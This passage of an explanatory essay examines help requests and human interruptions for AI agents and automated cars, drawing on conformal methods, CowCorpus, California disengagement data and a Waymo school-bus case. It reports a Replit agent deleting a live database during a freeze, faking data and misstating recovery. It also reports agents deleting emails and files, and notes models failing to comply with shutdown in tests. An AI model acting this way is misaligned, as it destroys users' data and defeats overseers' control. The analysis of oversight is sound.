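2. She sorts the 99 probabilities and takes the fifth lowest, say 0.08, as the threshold.
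3. On a new task, the agent keeps every interpretation with a probability of at least 0.08. If exactly one is left, it acts. Otherwise it asks.

For the test folder, the agent might give 0.85 to "delete everything the entries lead to", 0.10 to "remove the links but keep the files behind them" and 0.05 to "leave the folder alone". Two interpretations pass the threshold, so the agent asks.

The guarantee follows from a ranking argument. If the new task comes from the same mix as the 99 old ones, the probability assigned to its correct interpretation is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 100. The agent drops that interpretation only if its probability is among the lowest five, which happens at most 5% of the time. So the agent acts on a wrong interpretation without asking in at most 5% of cases.

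This holds even if the agent is badly overconfident. An agent that often assigns the right interpretation a probability of only 1% ends up with a threshold of about 0.01, so it asks for help more often. The method doesn't work, however, if the right interpretation is missing from the agent's list.

The 5% is also an average over all tasks. If 2% of folders contain links, the agent can get every one of them wrong and still satisfy the guarantee.

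The ranking argument fails when new tasks differ from the old ones. Suppose none of the 99 past folders contained links, but a fifth of the new ones do, and the agent always assigns the right interpretation of those folders a probability below 0.08. It can then act wrongly on all of them and on 5% of the rest, which is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 24% of the new folders. The agent's confidence may look the same as before. Replacing the model with a newer version can also break the guarantee, because the old probabilities came from a different model.

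### Asking when help would improve the result

Kiyani and colleagues adjust the threshold as the agent works, so new tasks don't need to resemble old ones. They also apply the threshold to the probability that help would improve the result, rather than to confidence. An agent can be very unsure about a question that the person can't answer either, in which case asking wastes time.

The *missed-support error* is the share of cases in which the agent acted alone, out of all cases in which help would have improved the result. For any limit on this error, the policy with the fewest requests is provably one that asks whenever the probability that help would improve the result is above some threshold.

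An agent finds out whether help would have been useful only if it asks, so the algorithm sometimes asks at random when the score is below the threshold. If one of these random questions is useful, the threshold drops sharply. If a question asked when the score is above the threshold is useful, the threshold rises slightly. Useless questions don't change it. With random questions in 10% of low-scoring cases and a target error of 10%, each drop is 80 times as large as each rise.

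The guarantee requires no assumptions about the tasks, but it tightens slowly. With these settings and a step size of 0.1, the formula gives 95% confidence that the error is at most 68 percentage points above its target after 1,000 cases in which help would have been useful, and at most 6 points above it after 100,000 such cases. In the paper's experiments, the error settled at its target.

Random questions also let the agent catch some of its confident errors, as in the algorithm by Plaut and colleagues. If it asks in 10% of low-scoring cases, though, it misses nine out of ten confident errors until the threshold drops. The target counts every missed case equally, so a wrong answer about a table counts as much as the loss of a developer's files. Kiyani and colleagues leave it to later work to measure how much help would add.

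The experiments tested the method on medical diagnosis, questions about tables, household plans and mathematics, with three older language models. In all 12 combinations of task and model, a score learned from the task's text led to fewer requests than the model's own decisions about when to ask, at the same missed-support error. A score based only on the model's confidence was unreliable, and in some combinations led to more requests. Datasets and a stronger model supplied the help, so the experiments didn't include the delays and mistakes of a human helper.

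### People who step in on web agents

Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues studied interruptions in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) by recording 20 people working with an agent that operates websites. Each person did ten set tasks, such as comparing used cars, and ten of their own choice. They could pause the agent, take over and hand control back. The 400 recordings make up a dataset called CowCorpus.

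People took an average of 1.6 of the 8.7 steps in the set tasks and 0.9 of the 7.0 steps in tasks of their own. They stepped in when the agent clicked the wrong thing, kept repeating actions or couldn't handle a page. Some stopped it in advance because it had made an error on the same task before. Others realised what they wanted only when they saw the agent doing something else, as when it was buying toothpaste and they hadn't named a brand. A help request could have worked just as well in that case if the agent had known that the brand mattered.

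Guo and colleagues sorted the participants into four types.

| Type | When they step in | Whether they hand control back |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover | Rarely, and usually late | Seldom; they tend to finish the task themselves |
| Hands-on | Often, and fairly late | Some of the time |
| Hands-off | Rarely or never | Hardly applies |
| Collaborative | Selectively, and earlier | Usually |

The types are a useful description, but the researchers decided in advance that there would be four groups, and 20 people is a small sample to divide into four.

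An agent that could predict when its user was about to intervene could ask for help first. Researchers trained models to make this prediction and tested them on 251 steps, about 15% of which had an intervention. The best model was right on 85.3% of steps, the same accuracy it would have achieved by always predicting "no intervention".

The reported improvement of 61–63% is less impressive than it sounds because it is the rise in accuracy, in percentage points, over untrained versions of the same models, which scored only 18% and 24%. The F1 score for interventions is a fairer measure. It combines the share of interventions a model predicts with the share of its predicted interventions that are right. The best model scored 0.30, compared with 0.29 for Gemini 2.5 Pro without any training and 0.26 for predicting an intervention at every step, so people's interventions were still largely unpredictable.

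Users nevertheless liked an agent that asked at the predicted moments. Sixteen people rated it 36.8% higher on average than the original group had rated the earlier version, which used the same underlying agent. Only four of the sixteen had tried both, and the ratings don't show whether the new version led to fewer errors.

CowCorpus records when people intervened but not when they should have, so it can't be used to measure what share of the agent's errors they caught. A model trained on it, like AIM, can also learn to miss the errors those people missed. The researchers had to exclude the hands-off users from training because they provided no interventions to learn from.

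Even a well-timed interruption works only if the agent stops, and some models have failed to comply with shutdown in tests.

### Simulated users and short tasks

Most of the benchmarks that test how agents ask for help use a language model to simulate the user, and the simulated user can be too helpful. Tang and colleagues found that after an agent made a wrong plan, 43% of people's replies left out the fact it needed to correct the plan, compared with 7% of replies from an ordinary simulated user. When they adjusted the simulation to match the human sessions, its rate rose to 48%.

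Simulated users can also make things up. In *PersonaCUABench*, 78% of their answers added details that weren't in the task, and 9% contradicted it. Runs with a contradictory answer scored 0.14 on average, compared with 0.29 for other runs. A low score after a question may therefore be due to the simulated user's answer, which makes it hard to measure how much a good answer would have helped.

These simulated users reply immediately and have no other work to do. Unlike many of the paid testers in Anthropic's study, they don't start approving everything after the fiftieth question. They also don't stop the agent on their own when they see something odd in a log. The benchmarks can measure whether an agent asks a sensible question, but not how its earlier questions affect the answer to the next one.

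The CowCorpus participants were real people, but the assigned tasks took them about two minutes each, and the tasks they chose themselves took less than a minute and a half. Nobody in CowCorpus had to watch for as long as the drivers who crashed on the test track, who had been supervising a nearly perfect car for half an hour. Also, 58% of the tasks participants chose involved looking something up, where a missed error rarely does much damage.

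## Records of deployed vehicles and software agents

Records of deployed systems cover long periods of ordinary use, when mistakes can cause real damage. The longest public record of handovers comes from California, which from 2014 until 2026 required companies testing automated cars on its roads to report *disengagements*, the moments when a car leaves automated mode. The California Code of Regulations required each report to name who or what started the disengagement, such as the test driver or the car's software.

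A disengagement is an interruption if the driver starts it and roughly a help request if the car does, although the car then hands over the driving at once instead of waiting for an answer.

### Who started the handover in California

In *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)* (2024), an analysis for the US Department of Transportation, Khan, LeMaster and Najm found that test drivers initiated most disengagements.

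| | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Disengagements reported | 8,216 | 6,562 |
| Started by the test driver | 7,279 (89%) | 5,495 (84%) |
| Started by the car | 937 | 1,087 |
| Apple's share of all reports | 73% | 49% |

(The 2023 figures for drivers and cars add up to 20 more than the stated total.)

The drivers had instructions to take over if they had any doubt, so many of their interruptions were precautions. The totals therefore don't show that people caught five to eight times as many errors as the cars did. They also largely reflect Apple's own testing, because Apple filed so many of the reports.

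The split can be unstable within one company, as it is at Waymo, which runs the best-known robotaxi service. *Could Disengagement Reports Indicate Evolution of Autonomous Vehicles?* (2025) gives the yearly totals and ratios used to calculate the counts below.

| Waymo | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Started by the car | 13 | 6 | 151 | 6 |
| Started by the test driver | 90 | 17 | 141 | 158 |
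| Car's share | 13% | 26% | 52% | 4% |

The drop in the car's share within a year is more likely to have come from a change in the software, the test routes or the drivers' instructions than from Waymo's cars losing nearly all their ability to recognise their own errors.

The last reports under the old rules cover December 2024 to November 2025. Waymo had 174 disengagements in about 3.3 million test miles, or one every 19,000 miles, according to the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog in *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go 700 Miles*. Zoox had 20 in 1.2 million miles, or one every 61,000. These figures combine disengagements initiated by drivers with those initiated by cars, and they don't show that Zoox's cars are three times as safe as Waymo's.

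### Why the counts do not measure safety

Each company decided for itself what to report. Khan and colleagues give the example of Waymo, which simulates what would have happened if the driver had not taken over and leaves out the cases that would have ended safely. If a driver took over 100 times and the simulations showed that 5 of those cases would have ended badly, Waymo would report 5 disengagements, while a company with a broader definition could report 100. Between 2015 and 2022, Apple reported about 304 disengagements per vehicle and Waymo about 0.6. Much of that gap probably comes from the definitions, though some may be due to the cars.

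Even the regulator and the companies have described the rule differently. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV)'s *Final Statement of Reasons* describes the old rule as covering any deactivation, including routine and precautionary ones. But Waymo's report for 2016 left out many thousands of routine deactivations a year and quoted an earlier DMV explanation that the definition was meant to exclude them.

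Driving conditions also affect the number of disengagements, since drivers have fewer reasons to step in on quiet freeways than in a crowded city. City streets accounted for 60% of reported disengagements in 2022 and 24% in 2023, so the two years may reflect quite different kinds of testing. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, argue that a comparison needs matching definitions, driving conditions and opportunities for error, as well as an account of how the events came to be recorded. They add that severe crashes are so rare that comparing them statistically takes hundreds of millions of miles of driving. All the companies testing in California together drove just over 9 million miles in the latest reporting year, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026).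 In the same release, the DMV warns that the reports are not designed for comparing companies.

A more basic problem is that a careful driver raises the count while reducing the danger. A driver who watches the road but trusts the car to act, like those who crashed on the test track, adds nothing to the count until it is too late to avoid a crash. The count also leaves out near misses in which nobody takes over.

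### What California counts now

The California DMV dropped disengagement reporting because it believed the reports gave no meaningful insight into safety. According to its *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026), companies report crashes, mileage, hard braking and driverless cars that get stuck under rules that took effect on 28 April 2026. They also report takeovers, but only when a person is responding to a system failure, which the DMV defines as a malfunction or degradation that prevents the system from driving reliably.

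This sensibly removes many precautionary takeovers, but it may also remove the interruptions that matter most for confident errors. Khan and colleagues summarise a study that attributed 14% of disengagements in the 2021 reports to faults and 69% to "insufficiencies", such as missing an object or wrongly predicting another car's path. A car can misjudge a cyclist while all its parts work as designed. If companies don't count that as a malfunction, a driver's timely takeover may not appear in the new data unless the car brakes hard enough to trigger a separate report.

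### A remote answer that was wrong

A driverless car has no test driver to take over. When it can't interpret a situation, it can request *remote assistance*, in which a person elsewhere gives it information or advice but the car still does the driving. This fully counts as a help request because the car waits for a reply and then acts on it.

On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, asked such a question about a school bus and got the wrong answer. The bus had stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes what happened:

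1. The Waymo, with nobody inside, approached from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop for the bus.
2. It asked remote assistance whether this was a school bus with active signals.
3. A remote agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
4. The car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out.

Nobody was hurt. Five other vehicles passed the same bus, one of them following the Waymo, so people at the scene make this error too. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

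The four cases in the first section assume that the person answers well. In Austin, the car was right to stop and ask for help, but the remote agent's answer then removed the caution that was keeping it stopped. Asking had moved the risk of error from the car's judgment to the remote agent's.

Whether that is an improvement depends on who errs more often and how much weight the car gives the answer. Suppose a car estimates from its cameras a 90% probability that a bus is loading children, and remote agents answer wrongly 5% of the time. If an agent answers "No", Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of 9:1 by 5/95, which leaves a probability of about 32% that children are boarding. The car would drive on if it treated the answer as final, but if it treated the answer as evidence, it would wait or ask a second person, since a short delay does almost no harm compared with passing a bus that is loading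 children. A second "No" would lower the probability to about 2% if the two people's errors were independent, but they may not be if both are looking at the same unclear picture.

Waymo had already recalled the software of 3,067 vehicles in December 2025. It had found a problem that contributed to cars slowing or stopping for a school bus and then driving on, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Waymo said a November update had made its cars better than human drivers in these situations. But the violations continued after the recall, School Bus Fleet reports, and Austin school officials counted at least 19 in all. Improving the car's software would not by itself correct a wrong answer from a remote agent.

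### Software agents that deleted without asking

For software agents, the public evidence is mostly posts by the people affected and replies from the companies. In one of the best-documented cases, from July 2025, an agent made by Replit, a platform for building software, deleted a live database. The user was Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data, told fibs* (2025) reports that he had told the agent not to change any code without permission. Screenshots he posted, which SFist (2025) describes, show the agent acknowledging an instruction to "always show all proposed changes before implementing".

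Lemkin had also ordered a freeze on changes. According to a press account reproduced in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, he then left the project and came back to find the data gone. He therefore had no chance to interrupt the agent. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent told him restoring the database wouldn't work, but that he recovered the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it "unacceptable" in a post that NDTV reproduces.

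The table compares this case with the two deletions described in the first section: the emails that Summer Yue's OpenClaw agent deleted, and the 48,218 files that a developer reported losing to Claude Code.

| | Replit, 2025 | OpenClaw, 2026 | Claude Code, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the user told it to ask? | Yes, and had ordered a freeze | Yes, but the agent lost the instruction | Not as far as is known; the developer had told it to leave the originals alone |
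| Did anyone try to stop it? | No, Lemkin was away | Yes, but stopping it from a phone failed | No attempt reported |
| How long did they have? | He found out afterwards | Long enough to run to another computer | 103 seconds |
| What ended the deletion? | No human intervention | Yue, at the computer | No human intervention reported |
| Where does it belong among the four cases? | Probably rated safe, not noticed | Rated safe, noticed | Rated safe, not noticed |

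The Replit agent is hard to classify because its later explanation suggests doubt. According to Tom's Hardware, it wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking". But a language model can give a plausible account of its behaviour even if the account is false, and this agent was also wrong about whether the data could be restored. It is fairly clear that nobody was watching the agent.

Yue's case belongs in the cell where an interruption should prevent the harm, but hers took effect too late to save all the emails.

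Two of the three users had explicitly told their agents to ask. Such an instruction works only if the agent still has it and applies it at the right moment. Replit's response relied less on the agent's judgment. The company began automatically separating development databases from live ones, so that an agent working on one can't delete the other, and announced a mode in which the agent can only plan. Both measures can protect the data even when the agent is confident and the user is away.

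These accounts come mainly from the users themselves, and they can't show how common such deletions are. Users who press stop in time, or answer a sensible question from the agent, usually have little to report, so public incidents overrepresent cases in which both kinds of handover failed.

### How often coding agents ask and people stop them

Usage data also cover uneventful sessions. Anthropic's study of Claude Code found that Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Experienced users interrupted it in about 9% of turns, compared with about 5% for new users, even though they also let it run without approving each action in more sessions (over 40%, compared with about 20%). Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users replace step-by-step approval with active monitoring. Of Claude's own stops, 35% were to offer a choice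 between approaches and 11% were to seek approval for an action. Of the interruptions by users, 32% were to supply missing context or a correction, and 17% were because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Many stops by both Claude and users therefore had little to do with preventing harm. Claude itself classified the reasons, and the data end in early 2026, before Anthropic changed the default that made users approve each action.

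### The errors that neither side noticed

When an agent makes an error without doubting itself and the person doesn't notice, there is no help request or interruption to count. A low rate of interruptions can therefore mean either that the agent is good or that the people are inattentive.

| | Confident errors | Share that people notice | Interruptions | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
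| Good agent, attentive people | 10 | 90% | 9 | 1 |
| Poor agent, inattentive people | 90 | 10% | 9 | 81 |

Both teams record nine interruptions. The number of interruptions equals the number of confident errors multiplied by the share that people notice, so the count alone is not enough to work out either one. Request counts are also ambiguous, since an agent may ask rarely because it seldom errs or because it is overconfident.

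Studying the recorded cases more closely doesn't solve this. Waymo's simulations can show that a driver took over needlessly, but they start from takeovers, so they can't show when a driver should have taken over but didn't.

Once an agent asks for help, it is also impossible to observe what the person would have done without the request. If an agent asks before deleting a folder, nobody learns whether the developer would have noticed the danger and stopped the deletion. Ordinary logs therefore can't show how much the problems that agents miss overlap with those that humans miss.

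Finding the missing cases requires an observer independent of both sides. In Austin, the school buses' own cameras filled that role. A log of requests and answers might have made the January episode look like a success, since the car was unsure, asked a person and followed the answer. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman asks whether such violations had been happening all along without Waymo catching them or acting on them. In California, police officers now also serve as outside observers. Since July 2026, they can issue a notice when they see an automated car break a traffic law, and the company must forward it to the DMV within 72 hours.

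A company with a software agent could do something similar by auditing a random sample of finished sessions, including those in which nothing seemed to go wrong. Suppose it audits 1,000 out of 100,000 sessions and finds four harmful errors that nobody had flagged. The best estimate for all the sessions is then 400 such errors, with a plausible range from about 110 to 1,000. This estimate would be too low if the auditors also missed some errors, for example because they relied on the same passed checks as the agent and its user.
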